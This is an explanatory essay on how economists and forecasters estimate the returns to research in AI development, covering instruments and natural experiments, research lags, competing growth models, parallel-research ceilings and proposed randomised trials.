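Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for independent variation in decisions by the US Congress. They collected the research budgets of five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019 and identified 257 significant changes, defined as increases of at least 5% or cuts of at least 2.5%. They read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspaper coverage to find out why each change happened. They excluded 46 changes that were reactions to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus package. The changes they kept had other motives, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

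They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change. When non-defence funding raised the stock of government research by 1% at its peak, business productivity was eventually about 0.2% higher. The effect took several years to appear and was clearly distinguishable from zero only after eight to 15 years. The results for defence research were inconclusive.

The 0.2% includes indirect effects. State and local governments also built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after non-defence research funding rose, which could have raised productivity by itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted an estimate of this effect and found that 1% more government research capital directly raises productivity by about 0.11%. Without the correction, the funding decisions would have violated the exclusion condition.

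These results can be compared with earlier estimates of r for the US economy. Government research capital averaged 6.6% of GDP over the period and business research capital 6.3%, so the government's share was about 51%. If a dollar of each contributes equally and λ is 1, then 1% more research capital of both kinds raises productivity by about 0.11/0.51, or 0.2%. That suggests an r of about 0.2, close to the 0.25 to 0.32 that other methods give. The comparison is loose, partly because research capital loses value over time in these data, whereas ideas in the idea production function do not. Still, it gives no sign that reverse causality greatly distorted the earlier estimates.

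Fieldhouse and Mertens also calculate that non-defence research returned 140% to 210% a year. This is compatible with such a low r because a rate of return compares the value of additional output with the cost of the research. Dividing 0.11 by 6.6% of GDP gives a return of about 167%, which is high because the stock of government research is small compared with the economy that benefits from it. The high return is little evidence of whether automated research would accelerate.

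The two studies disagree somewhat about defence. Moretti and colleagues found productivity gains from the private research that defence spending encouraged, while Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear gains from defence research itself. The first study compares many industries and countries, so its data vary more than the single national series used in the second. Fieldhouse and Mertens also suggest that secrecy may limit the spread of military ideas, or that the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

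Small windfalls provide another source of variation in research funding. Lanahan and Feldman (2018), in *Approximating Exogenous Variation in R&D*, describe US state programmes that add money to certain federal research grants for small companies. Companies that win a federal grant receive the extra money without competing for it if their state has a programme, so two companies with equally good projects can receive different amounts because they are in different states.

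Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used these differences to study US Department of Energy grants. The department might favour technologies that were already advancing, which would make its grants look more effective than they are. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, an earlier version of the study used the wording of the department's funding announcements to link them to patent categories, then compared states with and without matching programmes to separate the effect of the money from the department's choice of technologies.

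Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent that grant recipients produced, others produced three more by building on their work. About 60% of these additional patents came from the United States, and many were in quite different areas of technology. An estimate based only on the recipients would miss three-quarters of the patents. A similar study of AI would have to track progress well beyond the companies that received a windfall. It would also have to measure efficiency, because a count of patents doesn't show how much A improved.

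### Possible instruments for AI

For AI companies, Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power, not to estimate r. Even for that purpose, the instrument's relevance depends on which version of the model is right. Economists measure relevance with the F-statistic, which should be at least 10 by a common rule of thumb. It is 125 in the version with raw computing power but 9.9 in the version with frontier experiments, where the instrument also more than doubles the standard error, from 0.18 to 0.38. Exclusion is also doubtful, because successful AI companies may push up wages in the cities where they hire, which would make local wages partly a result of AI progress. The sample is too small to resolve these doubts, and Whitfill and Wu say they are still looking for better instruments.

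Chip export controls are another candidate for a natural experiment, because they impose a sudden legal limit on computing power. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. However, the controls were meant to slow Chinese progress in AI, so they were partly a response to that progress.

The controls may also have changed computing power less than their dates suggest. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and used cloud services to get around the rules, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Stockpiling raises purchases before a rule takes effect and delays the shortage afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the controls alone cannot detect chips diverted through other countries or stop buyers from combining many weaker chips.

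The effect of the controls is hard to measure because they may also have encouraged secrecy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that its database consistently covers between 10% and 20% of China's AI computing power, and concludes that greater secrecy has had little effect on coverage. But a fall in coverage from 20% to 10% would halve measured computing power even if the actual amount stayed the same, and that drop could easily be mistaken for an effect of the controls.

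Exclusion is a bigger problem, because a shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to work on efficiency. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Chinese developers did so. Suppose that controls cut experimental compute by 20%, which slows efficiency gains by 10%, but the shift in priorities towards efficiency speeds them up by 6%. The estimated elasticity with respect to compute would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. Chinese companies can also adopt methods that others develop on unrestricted chips. Even a valid estimate would measure the effect of computing power, whereas r after full automation depends on the effect of research labour.

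A broader US rule, the framework for AI diffusion, could have allowed a comparison between countries because it sorted them into three tiers. The government published it in January 2025, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that it was withdrawn in May, before its main obligations took effect. Companies had four months to adjust their plans to the announced limits, so a study that treated January as the start of a compute shortage would be measuring reactions to an expected policy.

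Delays in chip deliveries could be a better source of variation in research investment if their cause were unrelated to AI progress, such as an earthquake near a factory. A company that couldn't rent replacement chips would have to run fewer experiments. But it might also have to shrink its next training run, which would affect the performance from which researchers infer A. A manufacturer short of chips may also serve its most successful customers first, so the fastest-improving companies would have the shortest delays. A researcher would need delivery contracts signed before the accident, and separate records of the computing power used for experiments and for training.

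Visa rules directly affect the supply of research labour. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, so a broad change in US immigration rules could have a large effect. But the change would affect all US companies at once, making its effect hard to separate from that of everything else that happened that year. Researchers who couldn't enter the country might also work for competitors abroad.

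Visa lotteries avoid some of these problems. In many years, the United States has had more applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas than places and has selected among them at random, so winning doesn't depend on how well a company's research is going. But the lottery changes a large company's research staff very little. If a company with 1,000 researchers applies for 50 visas and each has a one-in-three chance, luck typically changes its research staff by only about 0.3%. If other influences change its yearly pace of progress by 30%, estimating λ with a standard error of 0.5 would take more than 30,000 company-years of data.

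A single visa matters far more to a start-up with ten researchers, so about 160 company-years would be enough for the same precision. But start-ups' progress is probably more erratic, few publish enough for their efficiency to be measured, and a company that loses the visa lottery may hire someone else.

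## Delays between research and measured gains

Even if a lottery gave a company ten extra researchers, their work would raise measured efficiency only after a delay. They would need time to develop a technique, the company would need time to train a large model with it, and outsiders could measure the gain only after the model's release. Most estimates of r for AI ignore these delays. Ho and Whitfill, for example, compare efficiency growth in language models with the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget, without allowing for a lag.

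### Where the time goes

A new technique usually begins with months of experiments on small models, and many of these experiments fail. Developers then check that the technique still works at larger scales and wait for the next big training run. If a company starts one every six months, the average wait is three months. After the run, the model goes through post-training and safety tests before it is released.

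Some of these delays are visible in the public record. One of the techniques below, the mixture-of-experts layer, activates only part of a network for each piece of text.

| Step | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections: from image recognition to the Transformer | December 2015 | June 2017 | 18 months |
| Transformer: from publication to OpenAI's GPT-3 | June 2017 | May 2020 | 35 months |
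| Mixture-of-experts layers: from a language model paper to Google's Switch Transformer | January 2017 | January 2021 | 4 years |
| GPT-4: from the end of training to release | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |

The length of a delay depends on what counts as use. OpenAI had built its first, much smaller GPT model on the Transformer by June 2018, 12 months after the Transformer was published. The examples are famous successes, which may have spread faster than most techniques.

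Training takes longer than it used to. Chan and colleagues say current runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020, based on 38 models. Across all notable AI models, it has grown about 20% a year since 2010, also according to Epoch AI.

This trend has an economic limit, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date and the company can't upgrade a run after it starts. A run of T years then has effective computing power proportional to

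T e^(−gT)

where g is the combined growth rate of hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The best length is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples and hardware improves 1.35-fold each year, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. It expects training runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the limit would be only 4.6 months, so faster progress could itself shorten the delay.

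### How a delay changes the ratio

With a constant delay of D years, the idea production function becomes

g_A(t) = θ A(t)^(−β) I(t − D)^λ

If research input grows at a constant rate g_I, input from a time D earlier is always the same fraction of current input, e^(−g_I D). A delay of length D then only lowers the constant θ, and g_A/g_I still equals r in steady growth for any D.

The ratio of efficiency growth to research input growth is a misleading estimate of r when input growth has just changed. Suppose the true r is 1 and both research input and efficiency have grown by 0.7 a year. Input growth then rises to 1.1, but new research takes a year to affect efficiency. For that year the ratio is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64, which wrongly suggests that progress would keep slowing after full automation. If input growth instead fell from 1.1 to 0.7, that year's ratio would be 1.57.

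The error continues after the delay ends because efficiency growth also takes time to settle at its new rate. If λ is 1, the ratio over the first three years after the rise would be 0.87 without a delay, 0.76 with a one-year delay and 0.67 with a two-year delay.

A delay that changes length causes an error even if research input grows steadily. If the delay lengthens by d years each year, the measured efficiency of released models advances by only 1 − d years of research per calendar year, and the ratio is

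g_A/g_I = r(1 − d)

If a three-month training run becomes 1.4 times as long within a year, the delay grows by 1.2 months. That makes d equal to 0.1 and lowers the measured r from 1 to 0.9. Shortening the delay raises the measured r. If a company with an r of 1 cut the time between training and release from seven months to two within a year, it would appear to have an r of 1.42 that year. The company could not repeat this gain, because only two months of delay would remain.

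### Effort that pays off over several years

A single delay is a simplification, because one year's research usually produces some results quickly and others much later. Economists describe this with a distributed lag, which replaces current research input with a weighted sum of past inputs:

E(t) = w₁ I(t − 1) + w₂ I(t − 2) + w₃ I(t − 3) + …

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and research input begins to triple each year after years of doubling. Effective input E still doubles in the first year, then grows 2.7-fold in the second, 2.9-fold in the third, and threefold every year after that.

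Rapid growth makes the older terms less important. If input triples every year, the most recent term makes up 80% of E, even though its weight is only 0.5, because much less research took place in earlier years. For AI, the time until research has its first substantial effect may therefore matter more than how long its effects last.

Estimating the weights takes more data than AI researchers usually have. Each added lag term is another coefficient to estimate, and it also removes a year of data if the input record starts no earlier than the efficiency record. With eight yearly growth rates, a regression on a constant, ln A and current research input has eight observations for three coefficients. Adding inputs from the three previous years leaves five observations for six coefficients, so the coefficients have no unique estimates. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four companies for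 their study of computing power and labour. In a dataset like theirs, each extra year of lag could remove up to four observations, one per company.

More years of data would not help estimate the lag weights if research input grew at a constant rate, because each year's input would be a fixed multiple of the previous year's and any set of weights would fit equally well. In that case, leaving out the lag would not bias the ratio. But when input growth changes, a regression on same-year input tends to underestimate λ, because progress hardly responds to research effort in the year the research is done.

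Researchers with short data records usually assume a shape for the lag instead of estimating each weight. A curve with one or two adjustable parameters needs far less data, but the result depends on choosing the right kind of curve.

### What economists have found

Estimates of the lag differ greatly between kinds of research. In 1984, the economists Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman estimated that companies wait an average of 1.2 to 2.5 years between spending on research and earning revenue from it. In 1990, James Adams found a lag of roughly 20 years between academic research and its effect on manufacturing productivity.

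Agriculture has some of the best data on these delays. The economist Jean-Paul Chavas and a colleague studied 30 years of American farming. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they found that the effect of private research spending peaked after five to ten years, while public research had a small effect at first and a major one after 15 to 25 years.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, describe two standard models of public farm research. One spreads the research's effects over 35 years in a trapezoid shape, and the other spreads them over 50 years along a gamma curve, which rises to a single peak and then tapers off. Both start with a period in which research has no effect, because scientists need time to develop a new crop variety and farmers need time to adopt it. The effect eventually falls to zero as pests adapt or better varieties arrive.

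Studies of industrial research usually assume that it takes effect immediately and that its effects fade quickly. Alston and Pardey cite a review of 1,464 estimates of its rate of return, of which 88% allowed no time between spending and the first effect. Nearly two-thirds assumed that knowledge loses 15% of its value every year, which halves the effect of research in just over four years. For research of all types, Alston and Pardey quote a middle estimate of 6.5 years before the benefits arrive. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) argues that many economists get the timing wrong.

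Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested the competing lag shapes on long-run data for US agriculture. They rejected the models most common in studies of industry and economic growth, and preferred the 50-year gamma curve. With that curve, 1% more accumulated knowledge raises farm productivity by 0.21%. In steady growth, accumulated knowledge grows at the same rate as research, so this corresponds to an r of about 0.2.

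Alston and Pardey use the lag to challenge the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They calculate that US productivity growth per unit of research effort fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, but object to comparing each year's growth with the same year's research. A fixed lag cannot explain much of that fall. Research effort grew by about 3.5% a year, so comparing productivity growth with research from 25 years earlier would make research look about 2.4 times as productive throughout the period, without changing the trend. Their stronger argument is that knowledge loses value, so a growing share of research may only replace what has become obsolete.

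### Whether AI research pays off sooner

A lag of several decades cannot apply to most AI research, since models have improved greatly within a few years of new techniques appearing. Software is also adopted faster than new farming methods. Chan and colleagues note that companies can use improved AI systems for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years to manufacture and install.

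The lag differs between kinds of AI progress. A faster way of running an existing model can cut costs within days, and post-training can improve a model without repeating its pretraining. A new pretraining method produces gains only after another full run. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the generation time. Ord's examples range from seconds for the software around a model to decades for a new chip-making technology. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too. If a growing share of progress comes from post-training, the average lag may be shrinking even though pretraining runs are getting longer.

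The length of the delay also affects what an r above 1 would mean after full automation. Li and colleagues prove that in a model where every improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the AI workforce, efficiency never becomes infinite in finite time. ln A is multiplied by about r in each period of length D. If r is 1.4 and D is six months, ln A eventually doubles about once a year. This is still a huge acceleration, but with the same r and a delay of three months, ln A would double about every six months.

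### Dating progress by discovery or by release

Researchers can date an improvement to when someone discovered it, when a company first used it, or when a model containing it came out. Release dates are easiest to find, but they include delays unrelated to how hard ideas are to find. Discovery dates avoid this problem, but a discovery may not be usable until others have checked it. Li and colleagues point to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, three of which OpenAI withdrew a day later because of a sign error.

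The most relevant date for the feedback loop between AI and AI research is when a company starts using an improved system in its own research. Chan and colleagues note that companies use such systems internally before the public sees them. An internal model can therefore add to research input months before its efficiency appears in any public measurement of A.

Secrecy makes these dates hard to establish. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not describe the model's architecture or training method, so outsiders couldn't tell how old its techniques were. A company may also publish a method long after starting to use it, which makes the delay between discovery and use look shorter than it was, or even negative.

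Publication delays also affect the measurement of research input. If papers appear six months after the work they describe, and the resulting models appear a year after that work, the papers precede the models by only six months. A researcher who measures input by counting papers should use a six-month lag, while one who counts staff should use a one-year lag.

### Reporting r for several lags

Since nobody has measured the lag for AI reliably, researchers should calculate r for a range of plausible lags. Ho and Whitfill's figures show how much the choice of lag can affect r. Their estimate of efficiency growth in language models is 1.1, and their figures imply that OpenAI's research input grew by about 1.15 a year after ChatGPT's release. The table assumes a three-year record and two possible growth rates for research input before the release.

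| Assumed lag | r if earlier input growth was 0.7 | r if earlier input growth was 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| 1 year | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 2 years | 1.29 | 0.80 |

A lag of only six months could move the estimate across the threshold of 1, and the direction of the shift depends on what happened before the record began. Input data should therefore begin before the efficiency data by at least the longest lag considered. Researchers should also choose the range of lags in advance, because one lag can fit a short record well by chance or because investors foresaw the progress.

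Published estimates sometimes compare efficiency gains with research that took place later. Cunningham and colleagues use an efficiency figure for models released up to 2023, but their staff figures cover 2022 to 2025. If research input doubled each year before 2023 instead of tripling, their estimate of r would be 1.58 instead of 1.

Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by recording when each major technique first worked, when they first used it in a large training run, and when they began using the resulting model internally. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. Reports over several years would also show whether the delay was changing.

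## What carries over from the economics of ideas

Most of the corrections so far keep the idea production function and change the numbers that go into it. But economists designed that equation to explain why rich countries grow by a few percent a year, and it may describe AI research less well, especially once AI systems do the research.

### From Romer to Jones

In 1990 Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as the product of deliberate investment by firms in search of profit. Ideas differ from other products because one firm's use of a design doesn't prevent another from using it too. Romer concluded that a country's growth rate depends on its stock of human capital, roughly the number and skill of its workers. As Erdil and colleagues note, this is the idea production function with λ at 1 and β at zero:

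(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ I

Ideas never get harder to find, so r is infinite and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate permanently.

Charles Jones (1995) objected that research workforces in industrialised economies had grown greatly, but growth rates had not risen. Jones therefore allowed β to be positive, which makes steady growth equal to r times the growth of research input. Because the share of people who do research can't rise forever, long-run growth is r times population growth. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth but population growth limits its pace.

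The equation is designed to turn exponential growth in research into exponential growth in technology. Erdil and colleagues recommend it only where that pattern is plausible, and they use the pattern to decide whether A should be a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. This is sensible, but it means that steady growth is partly an assumption built into the measure.

### Chips, crops and medicine

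In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues applied the equation to individual technologies as well as the whole US economy. They measured progress in chips by transistor density, in crops by yield per acre, in medicine by new drugs and years of life saved, and in firms by growth in sales and similar figures. Then they divided each growth rate by the number of researchers to get what they call research productivity.

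Chip density grew by about 35% a year between the early 1970s and 2014, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. Research input therefore grew by about 6.7% a year, and r was about 5. For corn, research on better seed grew more than 20-fold in 40 years by the narrowest measure, while yields rose by less than 2% a year, so r was roughly 0.2.

Ideas are getting harder to find in both, yet their values of r differ 25-fold. In steady growth, output per researcher falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whatever the value of r. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore no evidence that progress would stall if research were automated. If software behaved like chips, its progress would accelerate strongly.

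In 2021 Alexey Guzey and colleagues criticised the study for using total factor productivity, which they think should never serve as a measure of innovation. This residual includes innovation and everything else that the statistics miss. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, when the country can hardly have been losing ideas. Erdil and colleagues list several choices that change the residual, including how economists value education and how they divide income between labour and capital. In one model, part of the residual comes from resources moving to better uses, which leaves less growth to attribute to ideas and lowers r.

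The best reply is that the case studies don't depend on total factor productivity. They use physical quantities, such as transistors and bushels of corn, and the research behind these grew much faster than their rates of improvement. This supports the claim about individual technologies, but not the value of r for the whole economy. The choice of cases is still a weakness, because Bloom, Jones and colleagues could report only those for which they found a convincing record of research.

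The criticism applies to some AI estimates too. A statistical model that attributes to algorithms any improvement not explained by computing power is measuring a residual, as total factor productivity does. Tracking the computing power needed to reach a fixed score is closer to counting transistors.

### A rival explanation

Another group of models explains steady growth without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In these models, often called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, a larger population develops more kinds of products. Research per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. A general equation covers both explanations:

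(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ (I/N)^λ A^(−β)

where N is the number of product lines. Jones's model keeps N constant. The purest form of the rival sets β to zero and lets N grow as fast as I. In steady growth, the equation gives

r = g_A/(g_I − g_N)

where g_N is the growth rate of N, so a researcher who ignores new product lines will underestimate r.

The case studies don't rule out the rival view. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which firms run out of ideas for their own products while new entrants keep the economy growing. Entrants start from the existing state of technology, and their number rises with the population. As Trammell argues in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, research can then get harder on every product without getting harder overall, because entrepreneurs replace exhausted products with new ones.

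Suppose an AI company triples its staff every year and efficiency also triples, so r is 1. If the number of separate projects, such as video, voice and robotics, grows 1.5-fold a year, research per project only doubles and r is 1.58. If the number of projects also triples, research per project stays constant. The historical ratio is then no evidence that ideas get harder to find, and concentrating an automated workforce on one project could bring rapid acceleration. This correction is probably smaller for AI than for consumer goods, since one language model serves many uses, but companies don't publish how they divide their staff between projects.

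Trammell also found that in almost all of these models, output could become infinite in arbitrarily little time if research effort moved quickly onto ever fewer products. Either economies have been extraordinarily wasteful in not concentrating research this way, or adding researchers to a single product brings severely diminishing returns. Trammell finds the second much more plausible. In the extreme case, no number of researchers could push a product's yearly improvement above some maximum. Automated AI research would then speed up to that maximum and stay there, even if the historical r were far above 1.

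Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher. Nearly all forecasts of automated AI research nevertheless use Jones's model. Trammell attributes this partly to chance, such as Jones's long-standing interest in AI. The intervals around estimates of r don't account for this uncertainty about the model.

### Why AI data can't settle the choice

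Taking logarithms of the general equation shows how economists test the two explanations:

ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln I − λ ln N − β ln A

If g_A has no long-run trend, the trends on the right-hand side of the equation must cancel. In Jones's model, growing research offsets the increasing difficulty of ideas, so I and A move together. In the rival model, I and N move together. Economists usually measure N by the size of the workforce or the economy, and then test for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each can move far from its starting point but the two never move far apart.

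The results conflict. Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt found in 2007 that US data from the second half of the twentieth century fitted the Schumpeterian model better. Peter Kruse-Andersen later found evidence for the semi-endogenous model in US data from 1953 to 2014, and Dierk Herzer also favoured it, using data from a panel of countries.

These tests need decades of data because the models' predictions diverge slowly. Suppose research growth falls from 5% to 2% a year while research keeps the same share of the economy. Jones's model predicts that productivity growth will eventually fall by 60%, and the rival model predicts no change. With λ at 1, the first half of that fall takes about 17 years. Data from several countries are more useful than data from one because the countries' populations and research shares have changed in different ways.

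AI would adjust much faster because its inputs grow faster, so a few years could in principle replace several decades. But research input has never slowed for long, and there are only a few leading companies. These companies also copy each other's methods, so they lack the independence that a cointegration test requires.

### Extrapolating to much faster growth

Research inputs for the US economy, chips and crops all grew by less than 10% a year, while AI research inputs double or triple annually. At that pace, an 18-fold increase, which took the chip industry more than four decades, takes between 2.6 and 4.2 years. Automation could increase research inputs even faster. If a company with 1,000 researchers could suddenly run a million equally good AI researchers, its research labour would grow 1,000-fold.

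A small error in λ matters little in historical data but a great deal after such a jump.

| Increase in research input | Pace of progress if λ is 0.6 | Pace of progress if λ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 18-fold | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000-fold | 63 times | 251 times |

The equation has a better record for large changes in technology than for large changes in research input. Chip density grew roughly a million-fold over the period that Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied, and its rate of improvement did not collapse. Assuming that A can keep rising therefore requires less extrapolation than assuming that progress will respond to a 1,000-fold increase in research as it did to an 18-fold one. Delays that economists could almost ignore at 3% growth also become important when research input multiplies within months.

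A further assumption is that AI labour works like human labour. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity of research effort, so they can predict the response to AI effort from the historical response to human effort. They explain that this could fail if AI is much better at improving some parts of a system than others, perhaps because the results are easier to check. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even an unlimited improvement in that process would only double overall efficiency. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall, even if r had appeared to be safely above 1.

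Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds a similar limit when AI can do only some research tasks. A small improvement in AI raises the pace of research in proportion to the share of the budget spent on machines. If that share is 30%, AI that is 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.3%. The share falls as AI improves, because money shifts to the tasks that still need people. In one version of the model, where a shortage at one task is hard to make up elsewhere, infinitely productive AI would make research only four times as fast if it did half of the tasks, and 100 times as fast if it did 90% of them.

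Economists disagree about how far to trust the extrapolation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which software research is fully automated and other research sectors are 5% automated. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, are more cautious about automating research without automating production. They conclude that growth may accelerate if many researchers can usefully work in parallel, but could also stay bounded.

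### A ceiling on parallel research

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes diminishing returns to parallel labour, but its model comes from the same semi-endogenous equation. With diminishing returns of this kind, each added researcher contributes less than the one before but still contributes something.

The ceiling that Trammell proposes does make them useless beyond a certain point. With P for the most research effort that existing tools can put to use at one time, the equation becomes

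(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) [min(I, P)]^λ

This is the usual idea production function when I is below P, but when I is above P, adding researchers has no effect until P rises. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example of a technology that raises P, because it allows a single project to use more computing power at once.

Consider a company with 1,000 researchers whose tools could coordinate 10,000. If automation gives it 100,000 and λ is 1, progress becomes ten times faster, not 100 times. What happens next depends on how quickly P grows. Suppose that after full automation research effort is proportional to A, and that P has become the tighter limit and grows in proportion to A^p. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(pλ−β), and progress accelerates only if

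r > 1/p

When p is 1 or more, the threshold is the usual 1, because P keeps up with research effort. The table shows how a lower p affects a forecast in which β is 1, r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| p | Threshold for r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 84% | 25 months |
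| 0.8 | 1.25 | 92% | 4.2 years |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 100% | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 123% | Never |

Past growth rates can therefore rule out an explosion in this model, but can't show on their own that one would happen. Trammell points out that if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, progress on fixed inputs won't explode in this model either. If they have improved faster, the outcome also depends on the ceiling. Ho and Whitfill's interval for r in language models, 1.07 to 3.21, implies a probability of about 97% that r is above 1. The same distribution gives an 88% probability that r exceeds the threshold at a p of 0.8, and 41% at a p of 0.5.

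Nobody has measured p. It may be low where computations have to wait for earlier results, because more chips allow more training runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Better algorithms could shorten some runs, but faster chips wouldn't help a company with a fixed stock of computers. Coordination between AI researchers may improve more quickly.

Trammell also lists ways automation could speed up research without a larger workforce. Automated researchers may develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and developers may learn to make them think more differently from one another. These gains could raise the pace of research even if P doesn't rise. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence incomplete on whether it will happen and especially on when.

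### Other fields as a reference class

Because there is so little data on AI itself, one option is to borrow evidence from other fields, as Forethought already does with computer vision. Erdil and colleagues' central estimates of the returns to software research are 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for SAT solvers, which solve logical formulas.

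Statisticians often combine a noisy estimate with the average of similar cases, a method called shrinkage. On a logarithmic scale,

combined ln r = (w₁ × ln r of the field + w₂ × average ln r of the class)/(w₁ + w₂)

where each weight is one divided by a variance. The first variance is the uncertainty of the field's own estimate, and the second describes how much the true values differ within the class. A noisy estimate moves a long way towards the average of a class whose members are alike, and hardly at all towards that of a very varied class.

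The table applies this to two estimates for language models by Ho and Whitfill. The first is the middle of their interval based on papers, and the second uses OpenAI's staff and computing power. The table uses the first estimate's margin of error for both. The five kinds of software average 1.5, and the calculation assumes that their true values typically differ from that average by a factor of 1.5. The wider class, which adds chips, corn and the US economy, averages 1.1, and the calculation assumes a typical difference of a factor of three.

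| Basis of the estimate | Original r | Combined with five kinds of software | Combined with all eight fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.85 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Staff and computing power | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

Shrinking towards the wider class barely changes the estimates because its members differ so much. Shrinking towards the software class lowers one estimate and moves the other across the threshold, so shrinkage doesn't consistently favour either fizzling out or acceleration.

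The case for shrinking towards other software is that these fields have a lot in common. Developers can test an improvement quickly and copy it at almost no cost, and a saving in computing power means much the same thing in each. Most estimates are also so imprecise that part of the gap between 0.8 and 3.5 may be noise. If the true values are closer together, the class average should get more weight.

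However, the software estimates count authors, papers or tests and mostly leave out growth in computing power. Combining them with the 0.96 from OpenAI would bring back the upward bias that including computing power was meant to remove. AI research also relies far more on equipment than most research. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a competitive firm using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering. One programmer's insight can improve a solver for logical formulas, while a new training method for language models may need months of experiments on thousands of chips.

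The selection of fields is another problem. Researchers can estimate r only where someone has kept a record of progress, and people tend to keep records in fields that are improving. Slow or stagnant areas of software are probably missing, which would make the class average too high.

Chips and crops are even harder to compare with AI, because r depends on the units of progress. Counting transistors per chip gives an r of about 5, but if a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of that number, an r based on usefulness would be 2.5. A doubling of corn yield has no equivalent in training efficiency. The software estimates are therefore the better reference class, provided that researchers count computing power in both the software and AI estimates or in neither.

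## Experiments and company data that could identify the returns

Every estimate so far depends on research effort that companies, governments or volunteers chose for their own reasons. An experimenter can instead assign it at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide which research teams get more people. Which teams grow then doesn't depend on how promising their ideas are, so reverse causality and confounders can't explain why teams that got more people make more progress than the others. Chance still could, but this becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. Random assignment can also separate the effects of inputs that have always grown together, by giving some teams more people and others more computing power.

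However, randomising a trial doesn't make it resemble research at a leading AI company. An affordable trial covers small models for a few weeks, while forecasting requires evidence about progress on the largest models over years. The comparison is also misleading if teams share ideas, because a small team that copies a large team's discoveries will look equally productive.

### Proposed experiments

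Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from theory and existing data, and that experiments were the best next step. They suggested giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets to see how much each group could improve algorithms. They also proposed controlled tests of how much progress comes from better data, and of how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

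Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both the researchers and the experimental compute that each team gets, which would show how easily one can replace the other. They expect this to be expensive, so they suggest the cheaper options of using AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps researchers. The trial could test whether one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 15%, their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company could give each model to a random half of its researchers. If output per researcher typically varies by 50%, the trial would need about 400 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain.

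### A trial of team size

Suppose a company wants to know how much faster extra researchers make progress when computing power is fixed. It randomly assigns 130 people to 26 teams of one and 26 teams of four. Every team starts from the same training code, has the same computing budget and works for four weeks. The outcome is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, in natural logarithms, which the company remeasures after the trial. The parameter is

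ε = ln(average gain of large teams / average gain of small teams) / ln 4

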